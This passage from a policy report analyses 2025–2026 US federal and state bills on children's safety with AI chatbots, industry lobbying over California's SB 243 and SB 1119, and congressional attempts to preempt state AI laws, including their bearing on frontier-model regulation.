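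The bill as introduced covers public websites, services and apps whose "primary function" is to provide an AI chatbot. That clearly includes ChatGPT and Character.AI, but it may not include Meta's chatbots inside Instagram, because Instagram's main function is social networking. Yet Meta's policy on "sensual" conversations was one of the scandals that led to the bills.

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the act as a rule against unfair or deceptive practices, with the penalties of existing consumer law. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* warns that adults would have to hand over identifying information to prove their age. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* points out that the introduced bill required no age verification, since its main duties depend on whether a company knows, or should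 infer from the circumstances, that a user is a minor. The foundation's warning therefore does not describe a legal requirement, though a cautious company might check ages anyway. The foundation's stronger argument is that writing one design for parental controls into law could freeze that design in place.

Committee staff told Axios that they wanted a law that would survive a First Amendment challenge (*Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*), which helps explain why so much of the bill concerns accounts and settings. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5, 2026.

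### The Kim–Husted bill

Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, announced their CHAT Act 2.0 in late July 2026. It sorts chatbots into three tiers by purpose, and the duties become stricter as the emotional stakes rise. The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026) sets them out:

| Tier | Main rules for minors |
|---|---|
| I: education | Reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human |
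| II: friendship and companionship | Reminder every hour, a prompt to take a break every 90 minutes, and no memory of earlier conversations |
| III: therapy or similar support | Use only under the supervision of a licensed professional, with hourly reminders and prompts to take a break |

Every company offering a companion chatbot would have to take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging self-harm or violence, talking to minors about sex, or simulating a romance with them. Every user would need to create an account and give their age and date of birth. If a minor expressed suicidal thoughts, the company would have to notify a parent.

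The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill. A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule, which can currently cost a company a little over $50,000 each time.

The definitions exclude any chatbot programmed for a narrow task, including "a productivity, research, or analytical chatbot". A company could argue that a general assistant falls under this exclusion, or that neither companionship nor education is its main purpose. If a court agreed, the bill would not have applied to the product in the Raine case. It would also be hard to apply to an assistant that a teenager uses for both homework and comfort.

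The sponsors included a clause to keep the bill from becoming a general rule for AI developers. Courts could not read the act to "prohibit or restrict the development, training, or licensing" of an AI model beyond its express requirements. The requirement that comes closest to regulating training is a duty to keep records of the data used to train therapy chatbots.

The bill went to committee when it was introduced and was not among the bills the Commerce Committee approved a few days later. The committee did adopt two amendments by Kim to the CHATBOT Act.

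### The SAFE KIDS Act

John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on June 23, 2026. It would cover most systems that accept open-ended questions and generate their own answers, including both ChatGPT and Character.AI. It would exempt tools used only for customer service or inside a business. A company would have to treat every user as a child until it had verified that the person was an adult.

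The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require companies to complete a written risk assessment before offering a chatbot to children, before adding a materially different feature or version, and every year afterwards. The assessment would have to cover the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and evidence from actual use. Companies would then have to take measures that reasonably reduce the risks, and publish a policy describing the risks and the measures.

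An independent auditor would test the chatbot every year through controlled accounts. The FTC would write standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The FTC would receive the full report in confidence, and the public would get a summary. The bill would also protect whistleblowers and create channels for parents, researchers and employees to report incidents.

The audit rules contradict each other if read literally. The company must pay for its audit, but the auditor must not have taken money from any chatbot provider in the previous three years and must promise not to take any during the audit. The company therefore could not pay its auditor, and a firm that did receive a fee would be disqualified the following year. The drafters probably meant to exclude only other kinds of payment, but they would need to say so.

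A company that failed to maintain a required safeguard would owe $1,000 per violation per user, or $10,000 for wilful sexual-exploitation violations and wilfully false information. If a missing safeguard affected a million children, the penalty could reach $1 billion. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps penalties for frontier model developers at $1 million per violation. The FTC would enforce the bill and could seek an injunction. States could keep laws that are at least as protective, and compliance would not be a defence against other lawsuits. These provisions avoid the problem that critics saw in the KIDS Act.

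### What the Commerce Committee kept

The SAFE KIDS Act did not get its own vote. When the committee approved its package on August 5, Senator John Curtis's office listed the provisions that other bills had taken from the act. The CHATBOT Act adopted reminders that the user is talking to AI, the bans on assisting suicide and providing obscene material, and the duty to alert parents. The Youth AI Privacy Act, sponsored by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, adopted whistleblower protections and limits on advertising and the use of children's data.

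Whistleblower protection is also common in frontier laws, but here it covers reports about how companies treat children. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that in the same meeting the committee removed the Markey bill's private right of action, which would have let families sue under the act themselves.

The members disagreed about features of the product. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) describes an exchange over how long a chatbot should remember a child's conversations. Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period, because memory helps with tasks such as learning a language, while Maria Cantwell thought unlimited memory was dangerous. Eight civil-rights and technology organisations criticised the package because it set no enforceable AI rules on transparency or discrimination for people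 of all ages.

It is unclear why the assessments and audits were left out, but any of several reasons could have been enough. They would have cost companies more than an on-screen reminder, and the FTC would have had to write audit standards for a new field. Cruz also wanted a bill that would hold up in court, and the SAFE KIDS Act's list of harms, which includes anxiety and depression, resembles the part of KOSA that has caused the most trouble.

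Neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act had a reported floor vote by early December, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first. Mollenkamp names no chatbot bill among the measures in the Senate's defence package. On November 16, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill that would stop companies from using arbitration clauses, which send disputes to private hearings, when a minor has been harmed online. It would help families bring cases like Garcia's in open court even if the chatbot bills lapse.

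### State laws on companion chatbots

The states have moved faster. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The law protects adults as well as children, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties.

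California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has similar rules on disclosure and crisis referral and adds protections for minors, including limits on sexually explicit content. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report yearly on their crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on the same day he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors.

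Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars them from generating sexually explicit or otherwise harmful content for minors. The bill's sponsor, Lisa Callan, said she would prefer a national law but was unwilling to wait for one, according to PYMNTS.

Counts of state bills vary widely. By June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures had recorded 464 bills since 2025 across 49 states and the District of Columbia, but its figure covers AI in fields such as healthcare as well as chatbot safeguards. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots as of August. Both figures are for bills, and most state bills never become law.

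Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank usually sceptical of technology regulation, worries that differing state rules will be hard to comply with. Ambrose opposes bans, time limits and universal age checks, but supports parental controls and rules for conversations about suicide, which overlap with what New York and California require. Few of these bills include rules on frontier models, although Utah's HB 286 combined them with child protection.

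### How close the bills come to general safety testing

The table applies the earlier test for catastrophic-risk provisions to the four federal bills and the three state laws.

| Measure | Covers a model never offered to children or the public? | Requires testing for weapons or loss of control? | Informs government? | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No | No | Only through investigations | Only to minors, for companions |
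| CHATBOT Act | No | No | Federal studies of children's use and of compliance | No |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | No | No | A federal study and yearly FTC reports | Only to minors, for unsupervised therapy chatbots |
| SAFE KIDS Act | No | Not by name; audits might touch on weapons instructions | Yes, a yearly audit report on child safety | A court could order compliance |
| California SB 243 | No | No | Yes, yearly figures on crisis referrals | No |
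| New York companion law | No | No | Only through investigations | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | No | No | Only through investigations | No |

The answer to the first question is no for every measure, because its duties begin when a company offers a product to users. On testing, only the SAFE KIDS Act comes close to a yes. It would forbid a company from knowingly or recklessly offering a child a chatbot that "encourages or instructs participation in activities that are unlawful". Auditors would have to check compliance with the whole act, and since building a bomb is unlawful, some might test whether a chatbot gives instructions for it. The bill treats unverified users as children, so this protection would also cover many adults.

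The overlap is still small. An auditor would test the finished chatbot with its filters on, and would learn little about what the underlying model could do for someone who removed them. The audit also would not examine whether the model could evade its developer's control. Once a company had verified that a user was an adult, the prohibition would no longer apply. Florida's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges, among other things, that a gunman sought advice from ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University. The bill's rules on what a chatbot may tell a child would not cover a verified adult asking for similar advice.

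The SAFE KIDS Act resembles frontier AI regulation much more in its procedures than in its subject matter. Like SB 53, it would require written assessments, published safety policies and whistleblower protection. It is stricter in some respects, because an outsider would run the tests to a regulator's standards, whereas SB 53 lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. A legislator could reuse this structure for catastrophic risk, but would have to replace the definition of harm, apply the duties before developers use a model internally, and find auditors who understand biological weapons, not just child development.

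California has taken up part of the idea through the outside audits in SB 1119, so auditors there may gain experience testing AI products even if Congress never adopts the federal version. But they will be checking how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager, which requires different skills from testing whether a model can help make a pathogen.

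## How AI companies shape child-safety rules

OpenAI supported SB 1119, the California law that requires those audits, even though legislators had named it after Adam Raine, whose parents had sued the company. OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a similar bill a year earlier. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift on state* (Forlini, 2026) describes the change as a new approach to state regulation. Google has also supported chatbot bills in several states, but critics think the bills' exemptions would protect companies more than children.

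### Why a company might support a bill

A company has little to gain from fighting a bill that will probably pass. Opposing child protection looks bad, and legislators are less likely to take drafting advice from a company that wants the bill to fail. The company can instead endorse the goal and ask for changes to particular clauses. Legislators have reason to listen because they need votes and a governor's signature, and because companies know how their products work.

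Suppose a 15-year-old without an account opens a chatbot inside a photo-sharing app, and it encourages the teenager to self-harm. A child-safety bill may not cover this chatbot if it defines chatbots as products sold for companionship or exempts those that are part of a larger service. Even if the bill covers it, the company may owe the teenager no special protection unless it knows that the user is a minor, which is hard to prove without an account. And if only the state attorney general can enforce the law, the family must rely on the attorney general to take the case.

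A company that gets its way on just one of these clauses might avoid most of the bill's effect on that product. Few voters would notice, because the title and the list of protections would stay the same.

### AB 1064 and the governor's veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. According to *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or violence or having sexually explicit conversations with a child.

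Amendments narrowed AB 1064 before the state Senate voted on it. In *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025), Common Sense Media welcomed the changes, which reduced the bill's cost and limited it to companion chatbots. More than two dozen organisations supported the amended bill.

"Foreseeably capable" was still a demanding standard. A developer can make harmful conversations unlikely, but it would struggle to show that nobody could have foreseen one, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time. A cautious company might therefore have blocked all minors. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because, he said, it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

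Industry groups had raised other objections to AB 1064. In the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*, a representative of one association complained that the bill treated everyone under 18 alike and let families sue. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media blamed the industry for the veto. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group that was campaigning for the bill, that technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against that year's AI bills. That figure covers many bills, and Newsom's objection follows from AB 1064's wording, so the spending does not establish that lobbying caused the veto.

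The evidence of industry influence is better for SB 243, the milder chatbot bill that Newsom signed the same day. The Computer and Communications Industry Association first opposed the bill, then supported it after legislators made changes, CalMatters (2025) reports. Child-safety advocates Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight shifted their support to AB 1064. Early versions of SB 243 required independent audits. TechNet, another trade association, later told the Assembly committee that legislators had removed the audits after "industry engagement" about their cost and the risk of disclosing company secrets. This is stronger evidence than an opponent's accusation because TechNet was describing its own side's success.

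### The ballot measure

In California, campaigners who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, filed such a measure a month after the veto, and OpenAI responded with its own. OpenAI's version mostly repeated existing law, while Steyer's would have banned children from using some AI systems, according to CalMatters (2026). Under both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have defeated Steyer's stricter rules without asking anyone to vote against a child-safety measure.

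On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to identify young users, block emotional manipulation and advertising aimed at children, and give parents more control. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that it also included yearly independent safety audits and enforcement by the state attorney general. According to a news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the merged measure dropped a clause in Steyer's version that would have let families sue AI companies.

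Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the measure's author. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was the campaign's only funder as of April, according to the encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents and lawmakers, and that OpenAI needed public trust to operate. Steyer said he would use whatever strategy got protections into law.

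Several of Common Sense Media's former allies objected. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California wrote to lawmakers that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. They also thought it defined "severe harms" too narrowly, leaving out emotional distress caused by chatbots. CITED's director, John Bennett, complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI. He also warned that any later change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, so lawmakers might be unable to respond to new dangers.

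Common Sense Media did not answer these points directly. It said the measure would be the country's strongest and most comprehensive law on young people's AI safety, whether voters or legislators passed it.

In March a larger coalition sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, argued that the measure would limit families' ability to sue, would set a precedent for companies to write their own rules, and "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children". The letter did not prove that motive, and the measure's yearly audits would have gone beyond SB 243. But the two-thirds rule was a problem whatever OpenAI intended, because it would have made gaps in the measure hard to fix.

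In January, OpenAI and Common Sense Media said they might withdraw the measure if the legislature acted. They later put the campaign on hold, and the measure did not go to voters in November. According to the Assembly committee, SB 1119 and a parallel bill then built on the measure's framework, so OpenAI influenced the starting point for the next negotiation.

### How SB 1119 changed before it passed

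Common Sense Media, Children Now and the Los Angeles school district supported SB 1119 in the summer of 2026. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The table compares the June 25 draft, as the Assembly committee described it, with the version that passed, as the bill's authors summarized it in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

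| Subject | June draft | Industry objection | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families' right to sue | For actual harm from any violation | Duplicates SB 243 and invites abusive lawsuits | Only for violations of the rules on crisis referrals, alerts to parents, default settings and harmful outputs |
| Alerts to parents | Within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of any covered harm | Crisis rules overlap with SB 243 | For a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or when the company knows that the child has self-harmed |
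| Risk assessments | Every year | Too prescriptive and complex | Before the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | Too subjective | Reasonable measures to prevent excessive praise or flattery |
| Independent audits | Every year, with confidential reports to the attorney general | Expensive, and expose company secrets | Still mandatory, with findings sent to the attorney general |

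Most of the changes addressed industry complaints, but some may have improved the bill. A company now has to look for dangers before it releases a chatbot, instead of waiting for a yearly deadline. The committee's own staff had also suggested clarifying the rule on flattery.

The change to lawsuits is harder to defend as a clarification. Under the act, a family can sue a company for failing to refer a suicidal child to a crisis service, but not solely because the company skipped the risk assessment that might have revealed the problem.

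On August 28, three days before the final vote, legislators amended the bill to narrow the right to sue, according to Politico reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter said the two did not speak directly, and no published evidence connects Altman's attempt to the amendments. OpenAI's letter supporting the bill is also dated August 28.

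In that letter, OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". The June draft would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. OpenAI argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and support longer-term learning. This is plausible, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in memory, because users find it harder to switch to a competitor from a chatbot that remembers them.

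*OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) lists the audits among the requirements the company strongly supported. TechNet had opposed them in July, so the industry was not united. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, complained about the cost of audits, which large developers can afford more easily than start-ups can.

The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4. Newsom signed it on September 10 with 12 other bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

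### Google and the state chatbot bills

Early in 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska introduced chatbot bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the texts and found that the six bills added similar protections for companies.

Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of another service. This exemption could cover some of the most widely used chatbots, including Google's and Meta's. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and those with the tightest limits let only the attorney general enforce them. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said some attorneys general do not have enough staff for this.

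The bills also limited when a company had to treat someone as a child. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, while Arizona's extra protections covered only minors with accounts. A company could suspect that an anonymous user was 13 without having to apply the rules for children.

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a March hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests someone coordinated them but does not show that Google drafted them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role.

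Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill, but he said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. He also opposed part of Hawaii's knowledge standard, but for the opposite reason from the child-safety groups. He thought even this wording could push companies to verify ages or collect more data about users. Child safety and privacy conflict here because a company cannot reliably protect anonymous children without trying to find out who they are.

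Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* recommends a federal law with guidelines for how AI interacts with minors, disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards and a procedure for questions about self-harm. Its summary of protections for minors does not mention audits or a right to sue.

Some bereaved parents preferred no law to a weak one. Cynthia Montoya testified against Colorado's HB 1263. Her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, had killed herself after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. The campaigner slowtechrevolution, who testified with Montoya, objected in *When "Child Safety" Protects Big Tech Instead* to phrases such as "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible". When a senator asked who would decide what these meant, a technology lobbyist said that companies would create an industry standard, though none existed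 yet.

Vague language is not always a concession to companies, because courts routinely decide whether someone acted reasonably. KOSA's duty of care depends on the same kind of judgment. A duty of care becomes much weaker when families cannot sue and the industry supplies the only available standard.

### Whether company involvement helps or weakens the laws

The case for involving companies is based mainly on what happened to AB 1064 and SB 1119. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 after strong industry opposition, while SB 1119 had OpenAI's support and became law with audits and a limited right to sue. But the legislature had passed AB 1064 without the companies' approval, and Newsom had promised to support a replacement. More families had also sued by the time he signed SB 1119. OpenAI's support probably made the bill easier to sign, but it is unclear whether Newsom would have vetoed it otherwise.

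The Colorado campaigner thought that weak laws also prevent stronger ones, because legislators later say they have already dealt with the subject. California is a counterexample, since it passed SB 243 in 2025 and a much stricter law a year later. TechNet did argue against the second law on the grounds that companies were still learning to comply with SB 243 and nobody yet knew whether it worked. That argument failed in California, where Newsom had already promised another bill, but it might succeed in a state where advocates have less influence.

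Child-safety audits do not test models for weapons risks. Their main benefit for catastrophic risk is indirect, such as setting a precedent for outside inspection, and the public loses that benefit when an audit is removed.

A right to sue could reveal more about a company's general safety practices. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents. In a case like the Raines', these could include records of how the company tested the model before release. The audit reports in the June draft would have stayed confidential, although the attorney general could have shared them with some researchers. Companies have a financial reason to resist lawsuits, but limiting lawsuits also reduces what the public might learn about testing.

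SB 1119 already lacked some broader proposals before the final negotiations began. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged AI companies to test models for delusional and excessively flattering outputs before release, let outsiders evaluate them, and prepare to recall dangerous products. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, later asked legislators to extend the bill to users of all ages. The June draft protected only children and had no recall procedure. Legislators may have left these ideas out because they expected opposition, or because they wanted a bill about children.

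A frontier provision would be more vulnerable in this kind of negotiation. Parents and child-safety groups defended the audits and the right to sue because they considered both central to protecting children. If a sponsor added a weapons-testing requirement to a similar bill and a company offered its support in exchange for removing that requirement, those groups could accept and still get everything they had asked for.

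## Child safety in the fight over overriding state AI laws

Since 2025, Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. Child-safety groups helped defeat the first attempt, so states remained free to pass laws on catastrophic risk. A year later, the White House was offering child-safety legislation in exchange for preemption of state laws, possibly including the frontier AI laws passed in the meantime.

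### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to their budget bill. The ban would have covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Republicans did not need any Democratic votes because they were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority.

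Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, thought the House text's definition of an automated decision system might include social media algorithms. The definition included any computer process that uses data analysis to produce a score or recommendation that influences a human decision. If it did include those algorithms, the ban could have blocked a state law on teenagers' feeds as well as one on chatbots. The text made exceptions for laws that mainly help people adopt AI, for criminal penalties, and for general laws that cover AI along with other technologies.

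It would also have blocked the RAISE Act, a bill then before the New York legislature. The exception for general laws would not have covered the bill, because it regulates only frontier models.

Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, but accepted that a single national rulebook could help small companies that struggle to comply with many state laws. Haykel objected because Congress would be removing state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

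Seventy-seven organisations asked congressional leaders on May 21 to drop the ban. Common Sense Media (2025) led the group with Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, a youth-founded organisation that had also campaigned for California's SB 1047. Their letter listed "hyper-sexualized AI companions", social media recommendations and whistleblower protections as subjects that states could no longer address under the ban. Of these, only whistleblower protection has much to do with laws on frontier AI. But the groups wanted Congress to remove the whole provision, so their success would also protect the RAISE Act.

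Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, added that the ban was policy and did not belong in a budget bill. Senate rules restrict reconciliation to budget matters, which probably explains why the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban in June as a condition of certain broadband subsidies. States that wanted the money would have had to pause their AI regulation. Haykel expected the practical effect to be similar.

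### The Blackburn–Cruz exemption

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, needed Republican votes, so he negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's Republican sponsor. At the end of June they agreed on a five-year moratorium that would exempt some state laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* quotes the exemption and sets out the case against it.

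The exemption covered "generally applicable" laws and cited as examples those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. To qualify, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" and only as reasonably needed to achieve the law's broader purpose.

A state law requiring companion chatbots to refer suicidal teenagers to a crisis line would seem to be on the list, since it is a child-safety law. But a chatbot company could argue that the law is not generally applicable because it covers only AI. If a court disagreed, the company could still argue that checking every conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts was an undue burden. The clause set no standard for how much burden was too much.

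Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought companies could make this second argument in almost every case. Social media companies earn money by keeping children online, so they could describe any effort to stop them as a disproportionate burden. She expected the clause to affect thousands of pending lawsuits, including the one that dozens of state attorneys general had brought against Meta. She also claimed that states, school districts and parents would have to prove there was no undue burden. This was a prediction, since the clause did not assign the burden of proof, but a company could have delayed a case for a long time just by raising the question.

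A court might have read the clause more generously and concluded that Congress wanted all child online safety laws to survive, because the clause gave child online safety as an example of a generally applicable law. Even so, families would have had to wait for that ruling during a moratorium meant to last only five years.

No such reading was available for frontier laws. They were not on the list, and they regulate AI models directly.

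### Why the moratorium failed

Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after making it, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. She said Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal laws such as KOSA and an online privacy framework. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

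The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. After Blackburn withdrew from her deal with Cruz, he had no compromise left to defend and voted for removal with almost everyone else. Many of the 99 senators who voted for removal would have accepted preemption on other terms, and several have supported it since.

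There is good evidence that child safety mattered. Children's organisations led the letter from 77 groups, the negotiators named child online safety in the exemption, and Blackburn cited KOSA when she explained her reversal. She was also protecting musicians. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of performers' voices, and the exemption's reference to voice and likeness would have given Nashville's musicians little protection if the burden test overrode it.

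The states' rights argument against the moratorium had the widest support among Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders opposing the moratorium, as 40 attorneys general from both parties had done in May. Senator Josh Hawley had promised to work with Democrats to remove the measure. Some of these officials also cared about children, but they would probably have objected to a ten-year ban on state lawmaking anyway.

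Child safety was therefore probably important to Blackburn's decision, which ended the only deal that might have passed. It is much less clear that child safety would have been enough without the governors. The moratorium's defeat also affected the regulation of catastrophic risk, although the vote was not about that. The moratorium would have prevented California from enacting SB 53 in September 2025 and New York from enacting the RAISE Act in December, or made doing so very costly.

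### The executive order and the White House framework

Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but Republicans dropped it in December 2025. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans had sought a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud. President Trump remained opposed to laws like the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, an industry-funded political committee, had made the act's author, Alex Bores, its main target in the coming elections.

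Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11. Because a president cannot override state laws by order, he created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also told White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

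Under the order, that draft could not propose overriding lawful state protections for children. The order also made exceptions for data-centre infrastructure and for state governments' purchase and use of AI, but not for laws on catastrophic risk. The exception for children limited only what the advisers could recommend to Congress, which made it narrower than many summaries suggested. The order did not expressly stop the task force from suing over a state child-safety law.

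The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* describes them as a four-page document that began with child safety. The White House asked Congress to require "commercially reasonable" age assurance and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also warned against standards that could cause excessive litigation, which suggests it wanted the new duties to be narrow.

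In the document, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws and to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new regulator. The document contained nothing on biological weapons, loss of control or reporting by frontier developers. Two days earlier, Blackburn had released her own, much longer draft, which did include duties for frontier developers. House Republican leaders endorsed the White House version.

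Transformer interpreted the framework as an attempt to split the coalition that had formed around AI. The choice of subjects supports that interpretation, since child safety and the cost of data centres appealed to Republican voters, while the framework offered almost nothing to Democrats or to groups concerned with catastrophic risk. But the White House also needed to answer the objections that had defeated the moratorium, which would have been reason enough to include child safety.

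### What a child-safety exemption leaves exposed

If Congress banned state AI laws but clearly exempted those protecting children, California could keep its chatbot laws, SB 243 and SB 1119, but would lose SB 53. If a developer's internal tests then showed that an unreleased model could help someone make a virus, no state could require the developer to have a published plan for handling that risk or to report a serious incident.

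A court would be unlikely to accept an argument from California that SB 53 qualifies for the exemption because a pandemic would kill children too. Almost any safety law protects some children, so the exemption would then have no limit. Judges would probably ask whether the law was aimed at harm to minors in particular, which SB 53 is not.

The exemption would also change how many people opposed the ban. In 2025, children's groups had to fight the whole moratorium because they did not trust the clause that was supposed to protect their laws. A clear exemption might have kept Blackburn's support, and the ban might then have passed. The clause's burden test, which Cantwell attacked as a threat to children, may therefore have helped save the frontier laws.

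Child-safety groups have reason to be wary of even a clear exemption for child-safety laws. Many of the lawsuits over children's deaths rely on product-liability and consumer-protection law, which also covers adults. A group that wanted to protect those lawsuits would ask for an exemption much wider than child safety, though it would not need to include SB 53.

### The June 2026 trade

By June 2026 the White House was offering new child-safety laws, having earlier offered only to leave existing ones alone. Stan reported that under the proposal, states would lose the power to regulate AI for three years, and Congress would pass KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age-verification requirement. Blackburn was leading the effort to finish the text.

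Her part in it largely fit her earlier position. When she withdrew from the 2025 deal, she said that Congress should pass KOSA before overriding state AI laws, and the White House was now proposing to do both at once. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that she would have benefited from a legislative victory and from Trump's endorsement.

The White House invited several conservative advocacy groups to discuss the package, among them the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. RAINN, a nonpartisan organisation against sexual violence, also attended. Officials met separately with industry representatives, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Participants said the White House wanted a package that could pass both chambers, but it would not say which individual bills it supported.

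The terms addressed many of the objections raised in 2025. KOSA would satisfy many child-safety advocates, and the NO FAKES Act would satisfy performers. But the package offered little to senators worried about states' rights, and John Thune, the majority leader, warned that there were many of them. Free-speech groups also opposed it. They had long objected to KOSA and to age verification, and preemption did not address those objections.

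The trade as reported had no clear benefit for reducing catastrophic risk, because none of the three measures Congress would have passed addresses weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The loss depended on which state laws Congress overrode. Blackburn's office promised no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", but a bill could have overridden all three state frontier laws without breaking that promise. The administration also disliked these laws the most. If Congress had overridden them, no state could have enforced its reporting or safety-plan requirements before mid-2029, and Congress would not have replaced those requirements.

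The deal had not produced a law by December. One reason may be that child-safety advocates got part of what they wanted without it. Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, who lead the two parties on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, began serious talks on the KIDS Act the same week as the White House meetings. The version the House passed on June 29 let states keep stricter child-safety laws and did not include a general ban on state AI laws. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had also seen little time for a deal before the election, and Zweifel-Keegan suspected that he preferred to wait until Democrats had more seats.

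### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

House members were already discussing a different bargain. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It too would have overridden state laws for three years, but in exchange it would have set federal rules for frontier models. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan wrote that she decided to work on the bill after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

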